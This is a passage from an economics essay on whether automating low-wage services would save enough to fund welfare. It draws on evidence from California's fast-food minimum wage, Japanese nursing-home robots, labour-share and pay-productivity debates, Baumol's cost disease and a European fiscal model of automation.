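The pattern was less reassuring after the 2008 financial crisis. *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets* (Aaronson and Phelan, 2020) repeated the analysis for 2010 to 2018. Job losses in routine occupations after a minimum-wage rise were twice as large as before and had spread to routine manual workers, such as dishwashers and laundry pressers. Interpersonal jobs also grew faster, but perhaps no longer fast enough to offset the losses. Gains and losses roughly cancelled for white and Asian American workers, while workers from other minorities lost jobs overall. The share of old earnings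 that displaced workers fail to recover was therefore probably close to zero in the early 2000s and has risen since.

This evidence is circumstantial, because none of these economists observed the machines directly. The classification of jobs is also uncertain. Lordan and Neumark's index counts petrol-station work among the least routine jobs, while Aaronson and Phelan list station attendants among the routine ones. Many attendants did lose their jobs to self-service pumps, which automated very little and relied on drivers to fill their own tanks. Basker and colleagues found that stations in states with a higher minimum wage had a larger share of self-service pumps, so some of what looks like automation after a wage rise may be customers doing the work.

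### California's fast-food restaurants

In April 2024, California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. If affordable machines could have done restaurant work, this 25 percent increase should have led the chains to install them.

Economists disagree about how California's $20 fast-food minimum wage affected jobs, although their estimates fall in a fairly narrow range. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) estimates that employment was about 3.5 percent lower after two years than it would otherwise have been. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) finds that actual wages rose by about 7 percent and far fewer workers left their jobs. Its 32 estimates of the effect on employment run from a loss of 2 percent to a gain of nearly 2 percent. Fortune (2026) reports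 that Michael Reich of the University of California at Berkeley found an 11 percent rise in weekly pay and no loss of jobs. A researcher at Northeastern University (2026) found the largest effect, an average cut of 8 percent in restaurants' on-site staffing, but that figure includes shorter hours as well as lost jobs.

Restaurants did buy machines. One franchise owner with 3,700 workers in California told CNN (2024) that he was adding kiosks to eventually remove the registers altogether, and that he wanted AI to take every drive-through order within a year. Researchers at UC Santa Cruz (2026) found ordering kiosks at all the Burger King, McDonald's and Taco Bell franchises they studied, and trials of AI voice ordering and automated dishwashing at some. But they had no comparison group outside California, and chains were installing kiosks elsewhere too.

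Kiosks can also increase how much customers spend. The president of the chain Dave's Hot Chicken told a trade conference in 2024 that kiosks were not necessarily saving money on staff, but that customers who used them spent 5 to 8 percent more per order (Food On Demand). The extra sales help the restaurant but do little to support the argument that automation would pay for welfare, since people would probably have spent much of that money elsewhere.

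California also gives a rough idea of what the machines cost. If machines could have done most of the work in a fast-food restaurant for clearly less than $20 an hour, the chains would have had a strong reason to buy them. After two years, people still did more than 90 percent of the work, even by the most pessimistic estimates. But two years is a short time for franchise owners to refit their kitchens, and Dube's wage and employment data end in September 2025, so they can't reflect the robots of late 2026.

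### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has subsidised care robots since 2015, mainly because its nursing homes can't find enough staff. The government expects a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040. In 2017 care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour (a little under $10), slightly above the average minimum wage of 902 yen.

*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) studied 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. About a quarter had at least one robot. Monitoring systems, which alert staff when a resident gets out of bed or falls, were the most common, followed by devices that help lift people. None of these replaces a carer. Homes that buy robots may be better run or more desperate for staff than others, so simply comparing homes with and without robots could mislead. To avoid this problem, Eggleston and colleagues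 used the number of robots that each prefecture planned to subsidise, which affected whether a home bought one but should not have affected its staffing in any other way.

By this method, robots raised total staff by about 26 percent. The whole increase was in non-regular workers, who have flexible contracts and often work part-time. Managers were less likely to report trouble keeping staff, and revenue didn't change significantly.

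The size of the effect is hard to believe, though its direction is more credible. The average home had 80 staff, so a 26 percent increase means about 21 more people, often because of a few bed sensors. The plain comparison gave a difference of only 3 to 8 percent. It is also unclear how a home with the same revenue could pay so many more workers. This may be partly because the survey counts people, not hours. If robots made the work light enough for part-timers, a home could replace one full-time carer with two half-time ones, which would raise its headcount but not its hours.

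Later surveys by three members of the same team, from 2020 and 2022, give more plausible numbers. Their summary for the Cato Institute reports that a home that doubled its monitoring robots from the average of about eight had 3 percent more care staff, or 1.2 extra people. Fewer workers quit. Homes with more robots, especially monitoring robots, used restraints less often and had fewer cases of bed sores, but homes with more mobility robots, which help residents move about, had more falls. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) describes carers shifting their effort to "human touch" tasks as machines took over some of their other work. These are associations, and homes that are improving for other reasons may also buy robots.

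The evidence on pay is thinner. In an earlier version of the 2017 study, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka found that robots lowered regular nurses' monthly wages, which they thought was consistent with a lighter workload. Many homes may also gain little from the equipment. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver*, a Japanese case study, cites a report that about half of the facilities with such devices did not seem to use them effectively.

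Robots in Japan's nursing homes seem to have made care better and carers' jobs more bearable, and they may have helped fill vacancies. But the homes still needed as many staff, so there were no savings on carers' wages to pay for pensions.

### Where the cost saving was real

The strongest case for a real saving is the Dutch petrol stations, which no longer needed a cashier, asked no extra work of drivers and charged less. Barcode scanners come next, at least once they had become cheap enough to install. American self-service pumps saved 23 percent of attendants' wages, and much of that was a real saving if drivers would otherwise have just sat in their cars. Supermarket self-checkout is doubtful, since shoppers' time and lost stock may cancel most of the gain. There is no good figure for the saving from restaurant kiosks.

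All of these are small compared with the savings needed to pay for welfare. If all low-wage services in the United States cut their combined pay bill of $1,086 billion by 23 percent, as the petrol stations did, they would save about $250 billion a year, or 0.8 percent of GDP, before the cost of the machines.

The petrol pump and the self-checkout till are limited guides to the future, however. Both automated the easy part of a job and left the awkward part to a person, usually the customer. Basker and colleagues point out that tasks like these need someone on the spot who can see and adapt, and the customer is always there. A robot that could see and adapt would not need the customer's help.

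### What robots can do, and what they would have to cost

A robot of that kind would have to be very reliable before it saved much work. If tidying a hotel room takes ten steps and the robot gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it finishes about three rooms in five without a mistake, and somebody has to find and fix the mistakes in the others. Success on a production line would not show that a robot could tidy hotel rooms, because a room that guests have just left is much less orderly.

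Some machines already do narrower jobs. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. They create no extra work for the passenger, so in principle they can save the driver's whole wage, minus the cost of the equipment and of the people who clean, charge and remotely assist the cars. A delivery robot usually stops at the kerb or the door, and the customer comes out to unload it. Where a robot cleans the floors, a person still has to empty the bins and clean the bathrooms.

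AI customer service needs no body, so it can spread much faster, and each extra call costs the company little. It saves work only if it solves the caller's problem. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024), a study of shop work, groups automated call centres with self-checkout, and callers can spend twenty minutes looking for a way to reach a human. The models of late 2026 can handle far more on their own than the phone menus that gave call centres this reputation.

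A success rate doesn't show whether a robot is cheaper than a person. What counts is the cost of each hour of human work that it replaces:

cost per hour replaced = (yearly cost of the robot ÷ hours it works in a year + supervision per hour) ÷ its speed compared with a person

A hypothetical cleaning robot that costs $60,000, lasts four years and needs $10,000 a year in repairs and power would cost $25,000 a year in total. It would work at half a person's speed. American cleaners and groundskeepers earn about $19.65 an hour on average.

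| Hours worked per year | Supervision | Cost per hour of human work replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | none | $25 |
| 5,000 | none | $10 |
| 5,000 | one person on $25 an hour for every five robots | $20 |

On a single shift, the robot costs more than the cleaner. If it works almost around the clock without supervision, it costs half as much, but having one supervisor for every five robots eliminates the saving. Reliability therefore matters at least as much as the purchase price, and better AI would help most by improving it. If one person could look after fifty robots, the cost in the last row would drop to $11.

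Low wages make all of this harder because there is less to save. A hypothetical kitchen machine costs $25,000, replaces 1,000 hours of work a year and costs $10 an hour to run. It would pay for itself in about four and a half years at the average American fast-food wage of $15.46, and in two and a half years at California's $20. The 29 percent higher wage nearly halves the payback time, so modest differences in pay can decide whether an owner buys the machine. Aaronson and Phelan note that for many years economists more or less assumed the lowest-paid jobs would cost too much to automate.

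Low-paid workers are also more versatile than one might expect from their pay. Someone earning $15 an hour in a small restaurant may take orders, fry chips, mop up a spilled drink and calm an angry customer within half an hour. A machine that does only the frying may save ten minutes of that work, but in pieces too short to cut from anyone's shift.

Automation in other sectors could further slow the automation of low-wage services. If software displaces large numbers of office workers and many of them look for jobs in shops and care homes, wages there will fall, and a robot that would have paid for itself at the old wage may no longer do so. Low-wage service jobs could then be among the last that firms automate, even if robots become able to do them.

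## How the gain divides between wages, profits and prices

When a restaurant replaces staff with a cheaper machine, the saving first goes to profit. Whether the restaurant keeps it depends mostly on what its competitors do.

A hypothetical town has twelve burger restaurants that all charge $10 for a meal. Of that, $3 pays the staff, $6.50 pays for food, rent and everything else, and 50 cents is profit, about the least that keeps an owner in the business. One owner buys a machine that does the staff's work for $1.80 a meal, 40 percent less than the staff cost, and earns an extra $1.20 on every meal. Then the others buy the same machine. One of them drops the price to $9.50 to win customers, the rest follow, and the price keeps falling until it reaches $8.80, where profit is back to 50 cents and customers get the whole $1.20 saving.

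A restaurant with an airport terminal to itself would pass on less of the saving. Each extra meal now earns it more, which is a reason to cut the price, but a lower price also brings in less from people who would have come anyway. In the standard textbook case, where every 10 cents off the price attracts the same number of extra customers, a monopolist passes on half of the saving, or 60 cents. If n equal restaurants compete by each choosing how many meals to sell, they pass on n ÷ (n + 1) of it, which is two thirds for two restaurants and 92 percent for twelve. If the machine replaces a cashier who had to be there however few people came, the monopolist has no reason to cut the price, because the saving doesn't depend on how many meals it sells.

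Most low-wage services, such as restaurants, cleaning firms and hairdressers, have many competitors, so automation would probably lower their prices. The Dutch petrol stations that removed their cashiers charged less afterwards.

The companies that make the machines may have fewer rivals. If only one firm sells a kitchen robot that works, it can charge restaurants $2.90 a meal for a machine that costs $1.80 a meal to supply, because that is still less than the $3 in wages it replaces. Competition between restaurants can then lower the price of a meal by only 10 cents, while the robot maker keeps $1.10. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described a similar risk for AI in general in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026). Firms with more data and computing power build better models, which help them build the next ones, so a few firms could pull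 far ahead. Barr also considered the opposite case, in which AI becomes a cheap commodity and the gains spread widely. He did not predict which would happen.

Which of these happens matters a great deal to poor households. Barr notes that the poorest half of American households hold less than 3 percent of the country's wealth, while the richest tenth hold 59 percent. If the robot maker's $1.10 went to households in proportion to their wealth, the richest tenth would get 65 cents and the poorest half about 3 cents. The real split would be even more unequal, because share ownership is more concentrated than wealth as a whole.

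### What automation does to wages

Economists often model production as a long list of tasks, each of which either a worker or a machine can do. Automation then affects wages in two opposing ways. It lowers demand for the workers whose tasks the machines take over (the displacement effect). It also makes the economy richer, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). The two meet in a simple identity:

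average wage = labour share × output per worker

Suppose workers receive 60 percent of national income, and machines take over all American low-wage services, where pay equals about 3.5 percent of GDP. The labour share falls to about 56.5 percent, which would cut the average wage by 6 percent if output stayed the same. If automation cuts costs by 50 percent and every displaced worker finds a new job, output rises by about 2 percent, so the average wage ends up about 4 percent lower.

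That result assumes a fixed stock of machines and buildings. If investors instead supply all the capital that firms want at the old rate of return, GDP in the model used earlier rises by about 8 percent. The labour share then falls only to about 57.5 percent, because people spend a smaller part of their income on the services once machines have made them cheaper, and the average wage rises by about 3.5 percent. The same automation can therefore lower or raise wages, depending on how much investment follows it. Without new capital, the average wage would rise only if the cost saving exceeded roughly 80 percent, assuming that people keep spending the same share of their income on each kind of task.

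*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. In its long-run formulas, faster automation raises wage growth only up to a point. Suppose the capital stock can grow by 5 percent a year and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is again 0.5. If the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by 1 percent a year, wages grow by 2 percent a year. If it shrinks by 2.5 percent, wages grow by 5 percent, the maximum. Beyond that point, automation outpaces the supply of capital. At 4 percent, wage growth falls to 2 percent, and above 5 percent, wages eventually stop growing.

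Automating all low-wage services over ten years would replace about 0.6 percent of workers' tasks a year, weighted by pay. This is slow enough for more automation to raise wages. Automating cleaning and cooking would therefore probably not impoverish workers in general by itself, though the conclusion would change if software were taking over office work at the same time.

Most of the displaced cleaners and cooks would look for other work that doesn't need long training, such as warehouse or building work, and the extra applicants would hold down pay in those jobs. The productivity effect would mainly help people such as electricians and nurses, whose work the new machines can't do and whose jobs the displaced workers can't easily enter. The average wage could therefore rise by 3.5 percent even if the lowest wages fell a lot.

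### The argument that a lower labour share raises wages

*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) is more optimistic. It argues that in rich countries a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them.

Autor and Kausik start from the identity above. Wages would be zero if workers got none of a country's income, and low if they got all of it, because machines would then contribute nothing and output would be low. Wages are normally highest at some labour share in between. Take a country that produces $100 per hour of work and pays workers 60 percent, or $60. If automation lowers the share to 55 percent and raises output to $115, the wage rises to $63.25. If output only reaches $105, the wage falls to $57.75. Wages peak where a further 1 percent fall in the labour share would raise output by exactly 1 percent. Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive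 economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the location of this peak depends only on capital per hour worked.

They then fitted a standard production function to American data for 1954 to 2019 and to about 26 years of data from Japan and ten European countries. In all twelve countries, they estimated that the labour share was above the level at which wages peak, so a fall in the share would raise wages. The effect was smallest in Italy and largest in Denmark. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 percent fall in the labour share raises the average wage by 2.4 percent. The American share fell by about 0.1 percent a year, which would have added 0.24 percentage points a year to wage growth, or 16 percent of all real wage growth over the period. More capital and better technology account for most of the rest. In the other eleven countries the share rose slightly, which by the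 same method reduced wage growth by about 6 percent.

The theorem is sound, but the estimates rest on a fragile step. In the simplest version of the formula, a 1 percent fall in the labour share changes the wage by this many percent:

(labour share × ln k) − 1

Here ln k is the natural logarithm of capital per hour worked. The American estimate implies about $180 of capital per hour, so ln k is about 5.2. With a labour share of 62 percent, wages rise by 2.2 percent, close to the published figure. Measuring k in thousands of dollars changes only the unit, but k becomes 0.18, ln k becomes −1.7, and the same fall in the labour share lowers wages by 2.1 percent.

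This happens because the formula holds the level of technology constant while the labour share changes, and what counts as constant depends on the unit of capital. The data can't show which unit is right, because the regression takes this part of the formula as given and estimates only a correction to it. Even with capital measured in dollars, the formula gives a wage-maximising labour share of about a fifth, far below the share in any rich country. The 16 percent figure is therefore weak evidence, though a falling labour share may still have accompanied higher wages for the reasons the theorem describes.

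An average wage also covers only people with jobs. Low-wage services account for 19 percent of American jobs and 10 percent of pay. If all those workers lost their jobs and never found others, the average wage would rise 11 percent even if nobody got a raise.

The argument also depends on competition between firms. Autor and Kausik say that if the labour share falls because firms have gained market power, wages should fall with it. They add that even in the good case, some sectors may lose and inequality will rise, because few people own much capital. So it matters why the American labour share has fallen and whether workers have shared in past productivity growth.

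### Whether pay has followed productivity

The best-known evidence that pay has not kept pace with productivity is a chart from the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning American think tank. *The Productivity–Pay Gap* (2026) reports that the two rose roughly together from 1948 until the 1970s. From the end of 1979 to the start of 2026, productivity rose by 93 percent and the hourly pay of typical workers by 34 percent. Typical workers here are production and nonsupervisory employees, about 80 percent of the private workforce.

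Critics have long replied that such comparisons leave out benefits, use mismatched price indexes or pick the wrong workers. The Heritage Foundation's *Workers’ Compensation*, for example, rejects Barack Obama's statement that productivity had risen by more than 90 percent since 1979 and the typical family's income by less than 8 percent. Family income is a poor measure of what employers pay, since it depends on how many family members work and leaves out most of the cost of health insurance. The institute's chart avoids both problems by using hourly pay and including benefits. It also subtracts wear and tear on machines from output, which addresses a related complaint.

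The objection about price indexes is more serious. Workers care about the prices of what they buy, while a firm's ability to pay depends on the prices of what it sells. Hourly pay in American businesses rose by 5.4 percent in 2024, according to the August edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Consumer prices rose by about 3 percent, so pay bought 2.4 percent more, less than the 3.0 percent rise in productivity. But the prices of what businesses produced rose by only 2 percent, and by that measure pay rose by 3.3 percent, slightly faster than productivity. Later revisions changed these figures a little. Over several decades, such a difference can create a large gap between pay and productivity even if employers pass on every dollar.

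Differing price indexes can't explain most of the gap between pay and productivity for ordinary workers. In an earlier report, the Economic Policy Institute removed their effect and looked at the median worker, who earns more than half of workers and less than the other half. Median hourly pay, including benefits, rose from $20.48 in 1979 to $23.15 in 2017, in 2019 dollars. If it had kept up with productivity, it would have reached $33.10, 43 percent more than the actual 2017 figure.

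The remaining dispute is mainly about whose pay to count. The Heritage Foundation's case rests on average compensation, which includes the salaries of executives and surgeons. The average is the right figure for judging whether firms as a whole still pay workers for what they produce, but the pay of the lowest earners matters more for the claim about welfare. According to the Economic Policy Institute, real wages grew between 1979 and 2019 by 160 percent for the top 1 percent of earners, by 15 percent at the median and by 3 percent at the 10th percentile, where many cleaners and cashiers are. The institute's measure of productivity rose by 73 percent over the same period.

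In *Productivity and Pay* (2018), the economists Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers asked instead whether pay grows faster in years when productivity grows faster. They found that since 1973, an extra percentage point of productivity growth has gone with 0.7 to 1 point of extra growth in median pay. This fits with the gap in the chart if something else was holding down typical pay the whole time, and pay would have done even worse without the productivity growth. The result gives some reason to hope that automation will raise wages, but it covers productivity growth from every source, and a better motor that makes a worker faster may do more for pay than a self-service till that replaces her.

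The dispute over price indexes doesn't affect the labour share, which is workers' pay in dollars divided by output in dollars. In its revised release of December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share at 52.7 percent of business output for the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the previous year, productivity grew by 2.4 percent and real hourly pay by 0.7 percent, while profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations grew by 18.7 percent. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a November speech in which Barr said the share had stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and started to fall in 2001. If it were still 62.5 percent, the middle of that range, average pay would be about 19 percent higher for the same output. That difference accounts for somewhat less than half of the gap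 in the institute's chart, and most of the rest is probably between highly paid employees and everyone else.

Other measures of the labour share give different figures. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts employees' pay at 49.6 percent of gross domestic income. This measure covers the whole economy and counts none of self-employed people's income as pay. The bureau's measure leaves out government and nonprofit organisations, and assumes that the self-employed earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. That assumption is a guess, because nobody can observe how much of a shopkeeper's income is pay for work and how much is profit.

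Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income*, accepts the figures but denies that shareholders received the difference. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries rose by 68 percent and corporate profits after tax rose by 113 percent. But dividends and interest paid to individuals rose by only 52 percent, because companies kept most of the extra profit. Rental income rose by 92 percent, and much of it is an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. Taxes on production rose by 87 percent.

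The point about taxes holds, because that money did reach the treasury. The other points are weaker. Profits that a company keeps still belong to its shareholders and make their shares more valuable. The bureau's measure of business output leaves out owner-occupied housing, so the rent homeowners are assumed to pay themselves can't explain why the labour share in that measure is at a record low.

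Economists agree less about the cause. The Economic Policy Institute attributes 55 percent of the gap between productivity and median pay to high unemployment, weaker unions and the way governments managed globalisation. For the lowest earners, it blames unemployment and a minimum wage that failed to keep up with prices. It finds that automation had no effect on median wages for at least 25 years. Stansbury and Summers also blamed workers' loss of bargaining power in a later paper. Others think technology played a much larger part. The effects of technology and bargaining power are hard to separate, since a worker whom a machine could replace is in a bad position to ask for a raise.

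If the institute is right, the record mainly shows what happens to productivity gains when workers have weak bargaining power, and shows little about how automation itself affects wages. That would be bad news for people in low-wage services, few of whom belong to a union. Governments could then change the outcome, for instance by raising the minimum wage, although that would give employers another reason to automate.

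### What cheaper services do for poor households

Lower prices could help even people whose pay never rises. In *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low*, McGeever expects most of the gains from AI to go to shareholders, but cites the economist Tiffany Wilding's view that AI could raise real incomes by making health care and business services cheaper. How much poor people would gain from cheaper low-wage services depends on how much they buy of those services.

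The poorest fifth of American households spend little on low-wage services. These households spend about $33,000 a year each in total, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Consumer Expenditure Surveys of the early 2020s. This is more than their income, partly because the group includes many retired people who live on savings. About 5 percent of the spending goes on eating out and perhaps another 2 percent on haircuts, laundry, child care and other paid help. The table shows how much such a household would save if the prices of these services fell 20 percent and it kept buying the same things.

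| Item | Approximate share of budget | Rise in living standards | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-wage services | 7% | 1.4% | $460 |
| Housing, without energy | 35% | 7.0% | $2,310 |
| Food at home | 11% | 2.2% | $730 |
| Health care | 9% | 1.8% | $590 |
| Energy for home and car | 9% | 1.8% | $590 |

The household could gain slightly more than 1.4 percent by eating out more often once meals are cheaper. But a 20 percent price fall is a demanding assumption. In the burger town, where staff cost makes up 30 percent of the price, saving 40 percent of that cost made meals 12 percent cheaper. A 20 percent price fall would require saving two thirds of it. With a 12 percent fall, the household saves about $280 a year.

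Low-wage labour also goes into things that poor households buy more of, but it usually accounts for little of the price. A cashier who costs a supermarket 32 cents per customer adds 0.8 percent to the price of a $40 basket. If the supermarket could replace her at no cost and passed on the whole saving, a poor household would save about $29 a year on groceries. Rent would hardly change, since most of it pays for the building and the land. In cities that allow little new construction, landlords might raise rents and take part of what tenants save elsewhere, which is close to Altman's worry about expensive housing.

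Health care, which employs millions of low-paid aides, is harder to assess. Robots that did their work could make home care much cheaper, but Medicaid pays for a large part of the care that poor Americans receive, so the government would get much of the saving.

Richer households would gain more in dollars than poor ones from a general price cut, because the top fifth spend at least as large a share of their budgets on these services and their budgets are more than four times as big. A general price cut is therefore a bad way to direct money to the poor, even if perfect competition leaves firms with none of the gain.

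Saving $460 a year through lower prices is a clear gain for a retired couple, who have no job to lose. A household that lives on a cashier's wage also has to count any pay the cashier loses. At the average of about $16 an hour, she earns $460 in 29 hours, so if automation takes away more than four days of her work a year, the lower prices will not make up for it.

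## Whether automation makes public services and benefits cheaper

Automation affects both the cost of welfare and the income available to pay for it. Public services are largely people's work, and schools and hospitals have to pay roughly what other employers offer. The cost of transfers depends on the government's rule for raising them each year. Under many such rules, higher productivity elsewhere in the economy raises spending.

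### Baumol's cost disease

The cost disease is the rise in the relative cost of services whose productivity grows slowly. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, traced it to a difference between two kinds of work. A factory can make an air conditioner with less and less labour without the buyer knowing or caring. But a half-hour piece for five horn players takes two and a half hours of labour at every performance, and parents object if a school doubles its class sizes. Wages in the two kinds of work can't diverge for long, because people would leave the worse-paid one.

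An invented country of 100 workers, who all earn 20 crowns an hour, illustrates the effect on the budget. Eighty workers each make one toaster an hour, and the other 20 each give one lesson an hour. The government pays for the lessons with a tax on wages. Then better machines double the number of toasters a worker can make. A toaster still sells for 20 crowns, so factory wages rise to 40 crowns an hour, and the schools have to pay the same.

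| Per hour | Before | After, same number of lessons | After, lessons keep pace with toasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster makers | 80 | 80 | 67 |
| Teachers | 20 | 20 | 33 |
| Toasters made | 80 | 160 | 133 |
| Lessons given | 20 | 20 | 33 |
| Cost of a lesson | 20 crowns | 40 crowns | 40 crowns |
| Tax rate needed | 20% | 20% | 33% |

In this example, a lesson used to cost as much as one toaster and now costs as much as two, although teachers work just as well as before. If the government offers the same number of lessons, the tax rate stays at 20 percent, because wages and school costs have both doubled. The country is much richer, but the government has no money left over unless it raises the tax rate. If parents want the number of lessons to grow as fast as the number of toasters, the tax rate has to rise to 33 percent.

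Baumol expected city budgets to keep growing for this reason, since cities spend most of their money on schools, police, hospitals and similar services. He thought the growth was nobody's fault and couldn't be stopped.

He also put restaurants and shops among the activities with slow productivity growth. He knew self-service and supermarkets had made shop workers more productive, but doubted such gains could continue year after year. He would be wrong about those services if robots could cook and clean. But the robots would not lower the cost of a lesson, and they would increase it if they made the economy richer and raised wages generally.

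### Why a richer society can still pay

In a Policy Options article based on his 2012 book on the cost disease, Baumol argued that a society with growing productivity can always afford good schools and hospitals. The economist Joan Robinson had pointed out to him that if productivity rises everywhere, even slowly, everything takes less human labour to produce. People can therefore have more of everything, including the services whose relative cost has gone up.

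In his own extreme example, health costs would take 62 percent of the average person's income in 2105 if they kept rising at their recent rate, up from 15 percent in 2005. The Incidental Economist's *The Cost Disease*, a summary of one of the book's chapters, adds that the economy would be eight times as large by then. The remaining 38 percent would therefore buy about 3.6 times as much of everything else as people had in 2005. People in the toaster country likewise have more left even after the tax rise, with 133 toasters instead of 80.

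This answers the worry that society will run out of resources, but the government can still run short of money. Where the state pays for health care, an increase in health spending from 15 to 62 percent of income means taxes must rise by the same amount. The Incidental Economist calls this a political problem and adds that most of the growth might go to the richest 1 percent.

Andersen and Kreiner (2016), in *Baumol's cost disease and the sustainability of the welfare state*, prove that the tax rise need not hurt anyone. They imagine a government that keeps public services at the same level and raises each person's tax by exactly the amount that higher productivity has added to their after-tax income. Everyone can then buy what they bought before by working the same hours, so nobody has a new reason to work less. The extra revenue always exceeds the extra cost of the services, so the government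 can use the difference to improve them or cut taxes again.

The result depends on average tax rates going up at every income level. It also relies on the assumptions that production needs only labour and that everyone's wage grows at the same rate. Automating low-wage services would break both assumptions, since much of the gain would go to the owners of machines and some cashiers would earn less than before.

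Denmark's finance ministry expects higher productivity to be roughly neutral for the budget in the long run if tax rates don't change. Its reply to a question from parliament, *Svar på Finansudvalgets spørgsmål nr. 262* (Finansministeriet, 2017), explains that higher productivity in private firms raises wages and so tax revenue, but that public employees' pay and cash benefits rise with private wages. The state can gain modestly because about a third of public consumption spending goes on goods and services from private firms, and the prices of these don't rise. But it keeps that gain only if it doesn't buy more, and the ministry assumes that in the long run richer voters will want better services.

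### A model of automation and the budget

The Danish rule is about productivity growth that raises wages. Automation may raise profits much more than wages, and European governments tax profits less. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, published a model of this in November, with figures for the European Union in 2023. It covers automation by AI in general, and works as follows:

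1. The economy has a market sector, which sells goods and services, and a public-service sector (health, education, social work, public administration and defence), which taxes pay for. In each sector, production consists of many tasks that all cost the same in total.
2. Going by how income divides between capital and labour, machines do 54 percent of the tasks in the market sector and 22 percent in public services.
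3. Automation hands more tasks to machines. In the main scenario, the machines' share rises by 5 percentage points in the market sector and by 2.5 points in public services. Each switch at first saves 20 percent of the task's cost.
4. Firms can rent as many machines as they like at an unchanged price, and every displaced worker finds another job. Firms compete for workers until higher wages have used up the cost saving, which happens when wages have risen by 2.8 percent.
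5. Public services need more labour than market goods do, so the wage rise affects them more. Their cost per unit goes up by 1.5 percent relative to market goods.

The effect on the budget then follows from one equation:

T/Y = (1 + τc)sE − τK − τc − (τL − τK)sL

The symbols have these meanings and starting values:

- T is the cost of public services minus the revenue from taxes on labour, capital and consumption.
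- Y is value added, which is GDP before consumption taxes.
- sE is the share of value added that goes on public services, 18.3 percent.
- sL is the labour share, 51.9 percent.
- τL is the tax rate on labour income, 37.0 percent.
- τK is the tax rate on capital income, 19.6 percent.
- τc is the tax rate on private consumption, also 19.6 percent.

The term with sE counts public services at slightly more than their cost, because the country can't spend the same money on private consumption, which is taxed. The last term reflects the 17.4-point gap between the tax rates on labour and capital, so the treasury loses about 17 cents when one euro of income moves from wages to capital.

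With the starting values, T/Y is about −26 percent, which means the three taxes raise more than public services cost, by about 26 percent of value added. This surplus pays for pensions, other cash benefits and everything else governments do. Bastani and colleagues assume that this other spending keeps its share of value added, so any rise in T/Y is a rise in the primary deficit (government spending minus revenue, excluding interest on the debt).

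### Fixed services and services that follow demand

The outcome depends on how much the government offers once the country is richer. Bastani and colleagues compare two extremes. In one, the government provides the same number of school places, operations and hours of care as before. In the other, it provides what households would choose to buy if they paid the full cost. Richer households want more of these services, though the higher relative cost reduces the increase a little.

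The table shows the main scenario, worked out from the published starting values and results. The entries are rounded.

| Per €100 of value added | Before | After, services follow demand | After, services fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on labour | €19.2 | €17.5 | €17.3 |
| Tax on capital | €9.4 | €10.3 | €10.5 |
| Tax on consumption | €16.0 | €16.0 | €16.4 |
| Cost of public services | €18.3 | €18.4 | €16.3 |
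| Left for everything else | €26.3 | €25.5 | €27.9 |

If public services follow demand, output grows by 12 percent, but the deficit still rises by 0.87 percent of value added. This is because tax revenue grows by only about 10 percent, while the government has promised services and benefits that grow with the economy. If public services stay fixed, output grows by 14 percent and the deficit falls by 1.54 percent of value added. Private consumption then grows by 17 percent, while schools and hospitals offer no more than before.

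The government can also choose something in between. Public services could grow by 7.3 percent without changing the deficit. Households would want them to grow by 11.3 percent, so existing taxes would pay for roughly two thirds of the improvement people want. In this model, automation pays for better public services, but not for services that keep up with private living standards.

The cost disease adds less than 0.1 points to the deficit. Nearly all the rest comes from the fall in the labour share. Workers get about a tenth of the growth in value added and the owners of capital get the rest, though they had to supply 23 percent more capital to earn it. The deficit therefore rises most in countries with a large gap between their tax rates on labour and capital. When services follow demand, the deficit rises by 1.43 percent of value added in Slovakia, where the gap is 29 points, and by 0.41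 percent in Luxembourg, where it is 7 points.

These changes are moderate compared with other pressures on European budgets. Bastani and colleagues note that the increase in the main scenario is about two thirds of what the European Commission expects population ageing to add to public spending between 2022 and 2070.

The main scenario moves work worth about 4.5 percent of value added from people to machines, while low-wage services in the United States cost about 3.5 percent of GDP. With the results scaled down to match, the deficit would rise by about 0.7 points if public services followed demand and fall by about 1.2 points if they stayed fixed. The loss of revenue would probably be smaller than the model implies, because it applies one average tax rate to all workers and most countries tax low wages more lightly than high ones.

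### Who owns the machines, and how many there are

The model's main scenario assumes that residents receive all capital income. Automation looks much worse for the budget if foreigners own the new machines. If foreign investors supply all the capital that automation adds and pay tax on its earnings only in their own countries, the deficit rises by 2.9 percent of value added, whether or not the government holds services fixed. The treasury collects no tax on the machines' earnings and no consumption tax when the owners spend them.

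Governments can limit this loss by taxing capital income where the machines work. The deficit then rises by 0.8 points if services follow demand and by 0.2 points if they stay fixed. A European restaurant that buys a foreign robot would be in a better position than either case suggests, because the restaurant would earn the income from the robot. But if the robot's maker rents it out and sets the rent just below the wage the robot replaces, most of the saving goes abroad.

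The savings also depend on the supply of machines. Bastani and colleagues repeated the calculation with a fixed stock of capital, which may be closer to the first years of automation, before factories can build enough robots. In this case, the rent on machines rises until automating a task cuts its cost by only 3 or 4 percent, instead of 20 percent. Wages fall by 9 to 10 percent, and real output grows by only 0.6 percent.

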